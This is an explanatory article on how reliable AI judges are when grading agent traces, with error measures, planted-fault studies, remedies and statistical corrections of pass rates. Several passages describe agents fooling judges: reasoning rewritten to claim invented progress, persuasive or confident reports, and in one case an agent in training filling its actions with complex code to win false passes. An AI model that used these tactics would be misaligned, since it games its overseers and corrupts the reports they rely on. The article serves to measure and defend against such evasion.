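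Despite these results, some graders may do better when they can see the agent's reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* found that its judges passed fewer of the successful traces when the reasoning was deleted. Those judges had to interpret screenshots, and the agent's description may have helped them. The medical judges had the system's responses as text, and leaving out the reasoning barely changed their false alarms. A team can test this on its own grader by running the same pairs with and without the reasoning.

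### Harmless edits

A high Δ shows that judges treat faulty copies differently from their parents, but they might be reacting to something other than the fault, such as odd formatting left by the editing. To rule this out, Ghafouri made 60 copies with harmless edits, which reordered the fields of a request or added a trailing zero to a reported number (4.1 became 4.10). All 60 still passed the benchmark's grader and the stricter program. These edits made little difference to the judges' verdicts, so minor formatting changes can't explain the main results.

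The harmless edits are a weaker control for faults that remove something, because none of them shortened a trace. If a judge flags a trace with a deleted lab check, the reason could be the missing check or the trace's abruptness, and these edits can't show which. Deleting a redundant lookup from a correct trace would be a closer control.

### Faults that stayed hard

The next table shows how often the six judges, on average, flagged each kind of fault when they saw the full trace, including the reasoning.

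| Planted fault | Copies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a number but changes its unit | 60 | 99% |
| Uses another patient's record | 60 | 98% |
| Uses a valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% |
| Skips the lab check required before an order | 38 | 95% |
| Multiplies or divides a dose by ten | 18 | 93% |
| Claims an order that was never submitted | 60 | 80% |
| Orders, or fails to order, against the lab result | 60 | 78% |
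| Misreports a value from the record | 60 | 49% |

Δ was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, and between 0.45 and 0.74 for the other four. The skipped lab check belongs to the harder group even though the judges flagged 95% of the copies. With a Δ of at most 0.74, they must also have flagged at least 21% of the correct parents, far above their average false alarm rate of 6%. They seem to have been suspicious of orders that depend on a lab check whether or not the agent had made it. (The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 of the traces without the check.)

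Wrong values in the agent's orders were easier to detect than missing steps, although Ghafouri had predicted the opposite. Wrong values in the agent's report were the hardest to detect, and a majority of the six judges flagged only 35% of them. A judge can use general medical knowledge to recognise that an order for ten times the right dose is wrong. When the agent reports 1.9 instead of 1.4, both numbers may be medically plausible, so the judge has to find the original value in the record and compare them.

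Sometimes the judges made that comparison and passed the trace anyway. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that cleared a trace with a misreported value, and in nine, the judge's explanation acknowledged that the value contradicted the record. Showing those judges more would not have helped. Part of the problem may be that they had to decide whether the trace was unsafe, and a judge could consider a small misstatement wrong but harmless. If a grader is supposed to fail every misreported value, its instructions should probably include that rule.

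Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma's Δ was 0.73, against 0.81 for the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size, and it missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges caught all nine. All six judges are small by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks were short, so the detection rates may not hold for newer judges or longer tasks. Even then, judges should still need to see the system's responses, because no model can check a reported value against a record it hasn't seen.

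### Noticing what isn't there

Judges can struggle to detect omissions even when they are given the full source material. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the notes that AI software drafts from medical consultations. The judge received both the transcript and the note, so any fact missing from the note was still in the transcript. The researchers used 293 pairs in which they had removed a fact from a correct note, and 202 in which they had added or altered one.

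Their measure is also called paired discrimination, but on their scale guessing scores 0.5. It is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note worse than the correct one, with ties counting half. For a judge that answers yes or no, it follows directly from Δ:

(b₁₀ + ½(b₁₁ + b₀₀)) ÷ n = ½ + Δ ÷ 2

Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one GPT-family model, varying the prompt, the form of the answer and the number of times they asked. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. One judge had to say in a single answer whether the note was both supported by the transcript and complete. It scored 0.792 on added or altered facts (Δ = 0.58) and 0.539 on missing ones (Δ = 0.08). It flagged 40% of the notes with a missing fact and 32% of the complete ones.

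The gap was similar when the researchers reran two of the eight designs with a Gemini model. Omissions were hardest to detect when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. Even the best of the eight designs scored only 0.526 on these omissions, close to guessing.

The likely reason is that an added claim gives the judge something to look up in the transcript, while a missing fact leaves nothing in the note to check. To test this, Fox and colleagues had a model list the important facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. This method scored 0.786 on 131 omissions, while the best single-prompt judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on the same pairs across three runs.

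A written procedure can do the same job for agent traces. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every missing eligibility check. Its prompt included the procedure that required the check, so it could look for each required step. Omissions that no procedure lists are probably harder to catch. If Ana had said the headphones gave her an electric shock and the agent never passed this on, the judge would have to realise by itself that someone should have reported it.

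### When the view shrinks

Software often shortens a trace before the judge sees it. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) compared verdicts on the same runs before and after three kinds of shortening. In Ana's case, one action called "process refund" could replace the policy lookup, the eligibility check and the payment. A second agent could do the eligibility check and return only "eligible". Or the software could replace the early steps with a marker to save space.

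The study tested seven judges, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on four benchmarks. The judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when a combined action hid the steps, 30.9% when a second agent hid them, and 20.3% when the software removed early history. A verdict counted as lost if it became wrong or the judge no longer gave a usable one.

When a combined action hid the steps, judges asked for a direct verdict lost the correct verdict in 16.4% of cases, nearly always by giving a wrong answer. Judges that first had to decide whether they had enough evidence lost it in 34.5% of cases, with a wrong answer in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. Declining to judge is often right when the evidence is missing, so the higher figure doesn't make them worse judges.

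Like the flip rate in *Gaming the Judge*, these losses include some noise because they count changes in only one direction. A smaller test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B gives an idea of how much. Asking the judge again with the same shortened trace recovered 23–33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring only the names of the hidden actions recovered 34–54%, and restoring the exact steps with their results recovered 74–83%. Most of the loss therefore came from the missing evidence, and, as in the medical study, the names of the actions were a poor substitute for their results.

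Missing evidence can also make a grader too strict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im tested a safeguard in which GPT-4.1-mini had to approve each change to a shop's or airline's database before the agent could make it. The software showed the model at most 20 recent messages and only the first 800 characters of each. In one run, the status of a customer's order began at character 950, and the model rejected a valid change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status. In another, the software had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity. Nearly 60% of the shop's tool results were longer than 800 characters.

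However, showing a judge more of the transcript isn't always enough. Im's main judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, passed all 11 runs in which people confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change when it was given its usual shortened transcripts. It still passed 10 of them when given the full transcripts.

Human annotators can also be shown incomplete traces. Im found the same kind of truncation in the software that prepared traces for the annotators, and fixed it before they started labeling.

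### A renderer that dropped every tool call

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found a worse loss in the software of an earlier study. The renderer, a program that turned each stored trace into text for the judge, copied the messages and tool results but left out the field that holds the agent's tool calls. Agents often write no text when they call a tool, so the judge saw many steps as blank. In Ana's trace, the judge would have seen a blank step in place of the refund, followed by a confirmation of €108.

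From each of 30 traces, the researchers took the step where an error began and the nearest earlier correct step that also called a tool. Of these 60 steps, 53 appeared blank. The other seven contained some text but had lost their tool calls too.

The software gave no warning. It checked each file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. The renderer had left out the calls before the software calculated the hashes, so every file matched. A hash check can only detect changes made after the hash was recorded, so it can't detect that a file was wrong from the start.

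Xia and colleagues then restored the calls and compared the verdicts of five judges. Each judge read every step twice, and the researchers counted a step as flagged only if the judge reported an error both times. The table covers traces that end at the step being judged. Each cell gives the number of flagged steps before and after the calls were restored, out of 30 of each kind.

| Judge | Error steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Difference |
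|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 | 2 → 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 | 7 → 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 | −1 → 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 1 → 12 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 | 4 → 12 |

Three of the five judges seemed to get slightly worse after the repair if we count only the error steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, flagged 22 errors before the repair, when it couldn't see most of the actions, and 20 afterwards. But before the repair it also flagged 23 of the 30 correct steps, so it couldn't tell errors from correct steps.

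The judges treated the blank steps very differently. Claude Opus 5 declined to decide both times on all 26 blank error steps, and at least once on each of the 27 blank correct steps. The other four sometimes declined too, but they also flagged many steps they couldn't see:

| Judge | Blank error steps flagged (of 26) | Blank correct steps flagged (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 |
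| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 19 | 17 |

The five configurations also differed in their prompts, settings and how they received the text, so these differences may not be caused by the models. None of the judges identified the missing tool calls as the problem. Claude Opus 5 came closest by declining to decide, but the software counted that as "no error", which hid the warning.

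The missing calls also distorted a result in the earlier study, which tested whether judges flag more errors when they can see what happened after a step. With the faulty files, Claude Opus 5 raised 15 more flags on error steps and 2 more on correct ones when it could see the rest of the trace, a difference of 13. After the repair, the difference was 2. Later steps had seemed very informative mainly because the judge could see so little of the step it was judging.

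### Four obligations

Xia and colleagues propose four requirements for the software that prepares a judge's input, each with a test. They use the term "input assurance" for evidence that the input meets the evaluation's requirements. Several of the tests replace the judge with a small program that records what it reads.

| Obligation | What went wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Required content survives rendering | Every tool call disappeared | Render an action that exists only in the tool-call field, and compare the result with the stored trace |
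| Each checking program covers its requirements | Two programs accepted a tool result that no call had produced | Break every requirement on purpose, at the stage where the program should notice |
| A failed check stops later steps | The judge's stand-in read a file from a failed build | Make a check fail, then run the next step as usual |
| The judge reads exactly what the software last checked | The stand-in read a file that had changed after the check | Change a file after the check, and see whether the software refuses to use it |

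Each test also needs a valid input that the software must accept, since a program that rejects everything would otherwise pass.

The second obligation may be the easiest to overlook. Two checking programs, written separately from the same plan of ten requirements, both reported that the real files met all ten. Both checked that every tool call had a result, but neither checked that every result had a call. One was also supposed to detect changed files by comparing hashes, but it calculated both hashes from the same text, so they always matched. A second program gives less protection than it seems to if both programs can miss the same problem.

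The third failure shows another limit of hashes. When the researchers made the build fail, it had already written a defective file and calculated a hash from it. The next step found that the file matched the hash, so it carried on.

Xia and colleagues added three controls and tested them on 19 deliberately created faults. Stopping after any failed step caught 11, checking the files again just before use caught 4 more, and requiring a call for every result caught another 3. The last fault was a leftover script that never ran. The controls would still have missed a change to a file's line endings made before the software copied the file for the judge, because the hash calculation at that stage ignored line endings.

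This single case can't show how common such errors are in other graders. The researchers chose it because they had already found the fault, and they wrote the 19 test faults knowing how the code worked. But the tests take little compute because none requires a call to a judge model, and a team can run them before it blames the model for a bad verdict.

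## Whether a remedy makes a judge more discerning or only stricter

Even a judge that receives all the evidence may pass trap traces, so teams try to make it harder to fool by warning it, polling it several times or giving it tools. If it then passes fewer trap traces, it may have become better at separating good work from bad, or it may just be passing fewer traces of every kind. Even a useless judge that fails every trace would give no false passes.

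### Separating the two

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good traces and 40% of bad ones. After a remedy, it passes 75% and 22%. False passes fall by almost half, but false alarms rise from 10% to 25%.

A measure from psychology called d′ ("d-prime") shows whether the judge has become more discerning. Imagine that the judge scores each trace by how successful it looks, and passes every trace above some threshold. Good traces tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

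d′ = z(share of good traces passed) − z(share of bad traces passed)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Raising the threshold lowers both shares but leaves d′ unchanged. For the invented judge,

before: z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.53

after: z(0.75) − z(0.22) = 1.45

The remedy made the judge stricter and, if anything, slightly less discerning. Raising the original judge's threshold until it passed 75% of good traces would have cut its false passes to about 20%, below the remedy's 22%.

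However, when the good traces are the clean parents of the bad ones, paired discrimination (Δ) rises from 0.50 to 0.53, because the original threshold was too low. A judge that is only stricter can therefore still be an improvement, but a team can get that improvement more easily by adjusting the threshold.

The bell curves are an assumption, and estimating d′ precisely takes a lot of data. With 100 good and 100 bad traces, each of the two values above has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference between them could easily be noise.

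### Five remedies for misleading reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* shows that rewritten reasoning raises false passes, then tests ways to prevent this without retraining the judges. One remedy warned the judges to rely on the agent's actions and the screenshots, and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. The table shows how much invented progress raised the false pass rate with and without this warning.

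| Judge | Rise without the warning | Rise with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

A second remedy had the judge list the task's key requirements and check each one. This rubric helped some judges, but less consistently than the first remedy, and several still had rises of at least 10 points under either one. The rubric prompt also included explicit instructions to be strict. For example, if a task gave a price range, the judge had to fail the agent if its filter deviated from that range at all.

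For majority voting, the researchers sampled between 4 and 32 verdicts per trace. With invented progress, GPT-4o's false pass rate rose by about 93% in relative terms with 4 verdicts and 84% with 32. If voting left its original rate of 29% unchanged, using eight times as many verdicts reduced the absolute rise only from 27 percentage points to about 24. Voting helped more against confident wording, where GPT-4o's rise fell from 23% to 15%.

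Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 up to a point. Increasing its reasoning limit from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) reduced the rise caused by invented progress from 36% to 22%, again probably in relative terms. The benefit against confident wording shrank at the largest limits. In *AJ-Bench*, GPT-5 mini also did better with medium reasoning effort than with either low or high.

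The last remedy was to hide the agent's reasoning from the judge. This prevents rewritten reasoning from misleading the judge, but with the reasoning hidden, o4-mini passed about 13 percentage points fewer of the successful traces.

### The argument that these remedies only add strictness

*Gaming the Judge* concludes that the remedies mostly move the judge's threshold. The argument has four steps, the last of them unstated:

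1. The remedies reduce the effect of rewritten reasoning on the judges.
2. They also make judges pass fewer real successes. Strong warnings and removing the reasoning cut the verdict flip rate by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but cost 10 to 20 points of recall.
3. The judges that gave the fewest false passes on rewritten traces also passed the fewest real successes.
4. A remedy that helped judges tell real progress from invented progress wouldn't cost so many real successes.

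The third step is weak because it compares different judges rather than the same judge before and after a remedy. Some strict judges are also more discerning. On unaltered traces, o4-mini passed 80% of the successes and GPT-4o passed 92%, but d′ calculated from the published rates is 2.4 for o4-mini and 1.9 for GPT-4o.

The fourth step depends on an estimate of how many real successes a judge would lose if the warning only made it stricter, by raising its threshold. For a higher threshold alone to shrink GPT-4o's rise from 27 points to 18, GPT-4o would have to pass only 73% of real successes, a loss of 18 points. The same calculation gives losses of 20 points for o4-mini, 23 for Pixtral and 24 for Claude Sonnet 4. The reported losses of 10 to 20 points are mostly smaller, which suggests that the warning made the judges slightly more discerning.

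However, this estimate assumes that the researchers measured each rise from the warned judge's own false pass rate on unaltered traces, which their definition implies but the published figures don't confirm. If they measured it from the unwarned judge's rate, added strictness alone would explain a loss of only 2 to 7 points, and the reported losses would mean that the warning made the judges less discerning.

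A fairer test would compare the judges at the same strictness. A team could make the unwarned judge stricter, for example by accepting only its very confident passes, until it passed the same share of real successes as the warned judge. If the warned judge still gave fewer false passes on rewritten traces, the warning must do more than add strictness.

The test should also include successful traces with rewritten reasoning. The rewriting prompt describes the agent's run as failed, so the real successes probably kept their original reasoning. Without rewritten successes, a judge that had only learned to mark down cheerful reports would look discerning on the test, but it would also fail good work that an agent reported cheerfully.

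### How wording moves the threshold

Other studies find that a prompt's wording strongly affects strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs, which were all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. Longer, more detailed prompts nearly always made judges stricter, while accuracy stayed similar. The leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with the longest. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), loosening a safety rubric changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe".

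*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) measured d′ and the threshold separately, but in models answering requests, not in judges. Across 13 models, the type of system prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in the threshold and 8% of that in d′, after allowing for the prompt's clarity.

Showing a judge more work at once can have a similar effect. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that six judges caught more errors when they reviewed more planned actions together, but also rejected more correct plans. The judges were best at telling correct plans from flawed ones when they reviewed only one or two actions.

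Brown and colleagues tested remedies for a different weakness, the tendency of tool-using judges to believe a made-up note from a supposed expert. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was right in the cases where the judge had been wrong. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
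| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist requiring specific evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Instructions distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The warning made the judge less likely to change its verdict in response to a note, whether the note was right or wrong. If a changed verdict counts as accepting the note, d′ was 0.39 without the warning and 0.47 with it, so the judge became only slightly better at telling right notes from wrong ones.

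The warning still helped. A judge that starts with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 would end with about 72 after reading these notes, or about 78 if it also had the warning. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the researchers knew what kind of note to expect when they wrote the warning, and real notes would often agree with the judge.

### When more votes don't help

Majority voting reduces errors that change from one reading to the next. Consider two judges that each pass 30% of trap traces. The first has a 30% chance of passing any given trap, independently each time. A majority of three verdicts would pass about 22% of the traps, and a majority of nine about 10%. The second judge always passes the same 30% of traps and always fails the rest, so voting would leave its pass rate at 30%.

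Voting helps on a particular trace only if the judge would get that trace right more than half the time. Otherwise, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the step-checking judge for each trace. This raised the time per trace from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds with no measurable improvement. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42, the judge hadn't flagged the trace in any of its three verdicts.

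Those 32 unanimous misses are weaker evidence of shared errors than they seem. If each verdict independently had the single-verdict judge's 82% chance of missing a promise, all three verdicts would miss about 28 of the 50. The pattern across wordings is more convincing, since nearly all of the single-verdict judge's detections involved the false voucher. Its errors depended on the wording of the promise, which stays the same when the judge is asked again.

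Mohammadi also tried flagging a trace if any of the three verdicts was a flag. This raised detection of invented promises from 16% to 36% and false alarms on clean traces from 1% to 2%. But if 5% of all traces were faulty, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 82% to 70%.

Different models can share errors too. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, combining all six judges raised Δ from 0.81 for the best single judge to only about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. The majority vote caught 90% of the claims about orders that agents never submitted, compared with 80% for the average judge, but it did worse than the average judge on misreported values.

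### Combining a judge with fixed rules

Voting works better when the voters make different mistakes. The clinical study's rule-based checker compares an agent's actions with the full medical record. Its weaknesses are very different from the judges'. Both the checker and the majority of judges caught every wrong patient and wrong dose. The table shows the other six kinds of fault.

| Planted fault | Caught by the checker | Caught by the majority of judges |
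|---|---|---|
| Changes a unit | 30% | 100% |
| Uses the wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
| Acts against the lab result | 100% | 85% |
| Skips the required lab check | 100% | 95% |
| Claims an order that was never submitted | 100% | 90% |
| Misreports a value | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds | 71% | 87% |

Combining the two methods, so that a trace is flagged if either the checker or the majority flags it, caught 97% of the faults. The missed faults must all have been misreported values, since the combination caught every fault of the other kinds. About one in five misreported values therefore got through.

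Adding any second source of flags can only raise detection, so the 97% doesn't by itself show better discernment. Adding a coin toss would have raised the judges' 87% to about 93% while flagging half of the correct traces. The study can't measure the checker's false alarms on the clean parents, because every parent had to pass the checker to enter the test.

Of the 587 ordinary agent runs that the benchmark's own grader accepted, the checker flagged only nine. In those nine, the agent had decided, without looking up the lab result, that no order was needed. The checker therefore seems to add real evidence without many false alarms, at least for these short tasks.

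A checker helps only if it catches faults the judge misses. In Mohammadi's results, the step-checking judge caught 257 of the 300 faults, and the rule checker would have caught only two more, both early stops. Neither the judge nor the rules dealt reliably with invented promises.

Rules also take work to write and maintain, and their gaps remain until someone fixes them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes this problem in tests used to reward models for writing code. A test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time, so repeating the test doesn't average out the error. Systems that combine rules with an AI judge can also fail through the judge. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to get false passes by filling its actions with complicated code that overwhelmed the judge, until the researchers added a style check.

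### Letting the judge look for itself

A judge can also gather new evidence with tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the term in its title only for judges that do at least one real check, such as retrieving a document, inspecting a file or re-examining another judge's findings. Producing the same overall score again doesn't count as a check.

*AJ-Bench* tested such judges by replaying each agent's actions to restore the final state of the files, database or office program, then letting the judge inspect it. The table compares GPT-5 mini with and without tools, using d′ calculated from the published rates.

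| Task | Good traces passed | Bad traces passed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 65% → 75% | 37% → 9% | 0.7 → 2.0 |
| Slides | 33% → 71% | 14% → 16% | 0.6 → 1.6 |
| Text documents | 44% → 72% | 39% → 28% | 0.1 → 1.2 |
| Files | 66% → 75% | 42% → 38% | 0.6 → 1.0 |
| Databases | 74% → 71% | 46% → 35% | 0.7 → 0.9 |

Tools raised d′ in all five groups. The groups are small, with only 24 traces of text documents and 38 of spreadsheets, so the exact values are uncertain. But in most groups the judge passed more good work and less bad work, which greater strictness can't explain.

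A test with only trap traces would miss some of these improvements, because it can measure only false passes. On the file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed about half of the bad traces with or without tools, but tools raised the share of good traces it passed from 70% to 91% and its d′ from 0.5 to 1.4.

Tools didn't help every judge on every task. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score on the file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. DeepSeek-V3.2 misread a tool's output in about 56% of its mistakes on these tasks and reasoned badly from correct evidence in another 37%.

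One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The agent left one copy of each file in place. The judge confirmed this and considered the correct reading of the task, but decided the agent's interpretation was defensible.

Investigating more doesn't necessarily make a judge trust its own findings. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the false note overturned the two Claude judges' correct verdicts slightly more often when the judges took more turns (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). Harder traces may simply have needed more turns, but the result gives no reason to expect telling these judges to investigate longer would solve the problem.

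Direct checks are also expensive. *AJ-Bench* needed a separate cloud machine for each trace in its office tasks, and limited its main tests of tool-using judges to two models because of the cost. A team must also restore the state the agent left behind, which may be impossible if the agent worked on a live website that has since changed.

### Training the judge

Training can change both a judge's strictness and its discernment. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to judge coding agents and tested it on more than 43,000 traces. The original model passed nearly every trace, including almost all the failures. Fine-tuning it on example judgements made it much stricter. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of successes it recognised from 67% to 85%, with little reduction in the share of failures it recognised.

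The final judge recognised only 64% of failures. If it recognised the same share before reinforcement learning, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.4. Even if it had recognised 70%, d′ would have risen from just under 1.0, so this training seems to have made the judge more discerning.

These were ordinary coding traces, whose reasoning had not been rewritten to mislead the judge. *Gaming the Judge* suggests training judges on such rewritten traces, but no one appears to have published a test of this that reports both kinds of error. The training set would need successful traces with equally confident reasoning, or the judge could be rewarded for failing any agent that sounded confident.

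## Correcting judge scores with a human panel

No remedy removes all of a judge's errors, but a team can allow for them if it knows how often the judge makes each kind. People label a sample of traces that the judge has also graded, and the team uses the judge's error rates on this sample to correct its pass rate on a much larger set. This corrects the overall rate but not individual verdicts, so it helps with benchmark scores and release decisions but not with picking traces for training.

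### From pass rate to success rate

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 traces and 600 of them are correct. The judge passes 90% of correct traces (q₁ = 0.9) and fails 80% of wrong ones (q₀ = 0.8). It passes 540 correct traces and 80 wrong ones, so its pass rate is 0.62.

The team sees only the 0.62 and has to work backwards. Starting from the earlier formula for the pass rate p and collecting the terms in θ, the true success rate, gives

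p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the numbers above, θ = (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.42 ÷ 0.7 = 0.60.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. The correction works only if the judge passes correct work more often than wrong work, which is the case when q₀ + q₁ is above 1.

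The two rates come from the human labels. If people mark 100 traces as correct and the judge passes 90 of them, the estimate of q₁ is 0.9. If they mark another 100 as wrong and the judge fails 80 of them, the estimate of q₀ is 0.8.

If the team labels 100 traces that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, it gets plenty of both verdicts, but it has to weight each group by its share of all traces before calculating q₁ and q₀. In the example, about 87 of the passed traces would be correct and 13 wrong, while 16 of the failed ones would be correct and 84 wrong. Without weighting, these counts would give q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.87, and a "corrected" success rate of 0.68. Weighting brings the rate back to 0.60.

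### Why the interval needs both samples

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The judged traces are only a sample of the agent's work, and the labelled traces give only estimates of q₀ and q₁. For n judged traces and a separate labelled set with m₁ correct and m₀ wrong traces, Lee and colleagues derive this approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

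The first term comes from the judged traces and the other two from the labels. The divisor enlarges all three, because correcting for the judge's errors also magnifies the noise.

With 1,000 judged traces and 100 labelled traces of each kind, the corrected 95% interval is 0.60 plus or minus about 8 percentage points. Without correction, the judged traces alone would give 0.62 plus or minus 3 points. This interval is narrower but centred on the wrong value, and judging more traces would shrink it around that value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few success rates where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

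Judging more traces soon stops improving the corrected estimate too. Even with unlimited judged traces, the margin in the example would fall only from 8 points to 7, because the 200 labels would still limit it.

The team could get a similar margin, about 7 points, without the judge by having people label 200 random traces from the agent and reporting the share they passed. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when q₀ and q₁ are equal, the correction does better than this only if both are above about 0.85, however many traces the judge grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' replies, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. Even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

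The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1 mini judging six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

The formula uses the human labels only to learn about the judge, and ignores what they reveal directly about how often the agent succeeds. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. It starts from the people's pass rate on the labelled traces and adjusts it with the judge:

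θ = h + λ(p − p_L)

Here h is the share of labelled traces that people passed, p_L is the share of those traces that the judge passed, and p is the judge's pass rate on the large unlabelled set. The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. A later version called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate least noisy.

Suppose people pass 58% of 200 random traces, while the judge passes 60% of those traces and 62% of the large set. The labelled traces were apparently a little harder than the rest. With λ = 0.6, roughly the best value here, the estimated pass rate rises from 0.58 to 0.58 + 0.6 × (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.592.

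The margins below are for the running example, with 200 human labels and, where the method uses the judge, 1,000 judged traces.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7 points |
| Correction with q₀ and q₁ | 8 points |
| PPI++ | 5 points |

PPI++ also works better when the judge is poor. As q₀ + q₁ − 1 approaches zero, λ does too, and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. The other correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so its interval can grow until it covers nearly every possible success rate.

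However, PPI++ needs labelled traces that are a fair sample of the work it is estimating. Suppose the team labelled a set built to contain 100 correct and 100 wrong traces. People pass 50% of these and the judge passes 55%, so PPI++ with λ = 0.6 gives 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.54, although the true rate is 0.60. The correction with q₀ and q₁ still gives 0.60, because it depends on how the judge treats correct and wrong work, not on how much of each the labelled set contains. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation that held the agent's true success rate at 50% and varied the labelled set's from 25% to 75%, and only the correction with q₀ and q₁ stayed unbiased.

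PPI++ is therefore usually the better choice for a team that is evaluating one agent and has fresh labels on a random sample of that agent's traces. The older correction is better when the labelled traces have a different mix of successes and failures from the traces being evaluated, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same on both sets.

### A second agent with a more persuasive account

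That last condition is easy to break. Suppose the team uses its labels from the first agent to correct the judge's scores for a second agent. The second agent also succeeds 60% of the time, but its reports are more persuasive, and the judge correctly fails only 60% of its wrong traces.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| q₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| q₀ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
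| Judge's pass rate | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Corrected with the first agent's rates | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Corrected with its own rates | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The judge's raw scores put the second agent 8 points ahead, and the correction widens this false lead to 11 points. With the sample sizes above, the 95% interval for the second agent would run from about 0.64 to 0.79, which does not include the true value. The assumed change in the judge is realistic, since invented progress raised GPT-4o's false pass rate by even more in *Gaming the Judge*.

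If q₀′ and q₁′ are the judge's rates for the second agent, the error in its corrected score is

[θ(q₁′ − q₁) + (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.11. The weaker the judge was on the first agent, the smaller the divisor and the larger the error.

The rates can differ even if neither agent's wording has any special effect on the judge. Some failures are harder to catch than others, so q₀ depends on each agent's mix of failures. In Advani's data, false successes were 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. If a judge caught half of false successes and 95% of other failures for both agents, its q₀ would be 0.89 for GPT-5.2 and 0.59 for Qwen.

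Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately within groups of traces, such as short and long responses, and then combining the results. For agents, it might be useful to group traces by whether the final message claims the task is complete. But each group needs its own labels, which makes the panel's work more expensive.

### One calibration set for two models

Sharing labels between agents saves a lot of money, but it can go wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied how often this happens, using simulations and questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

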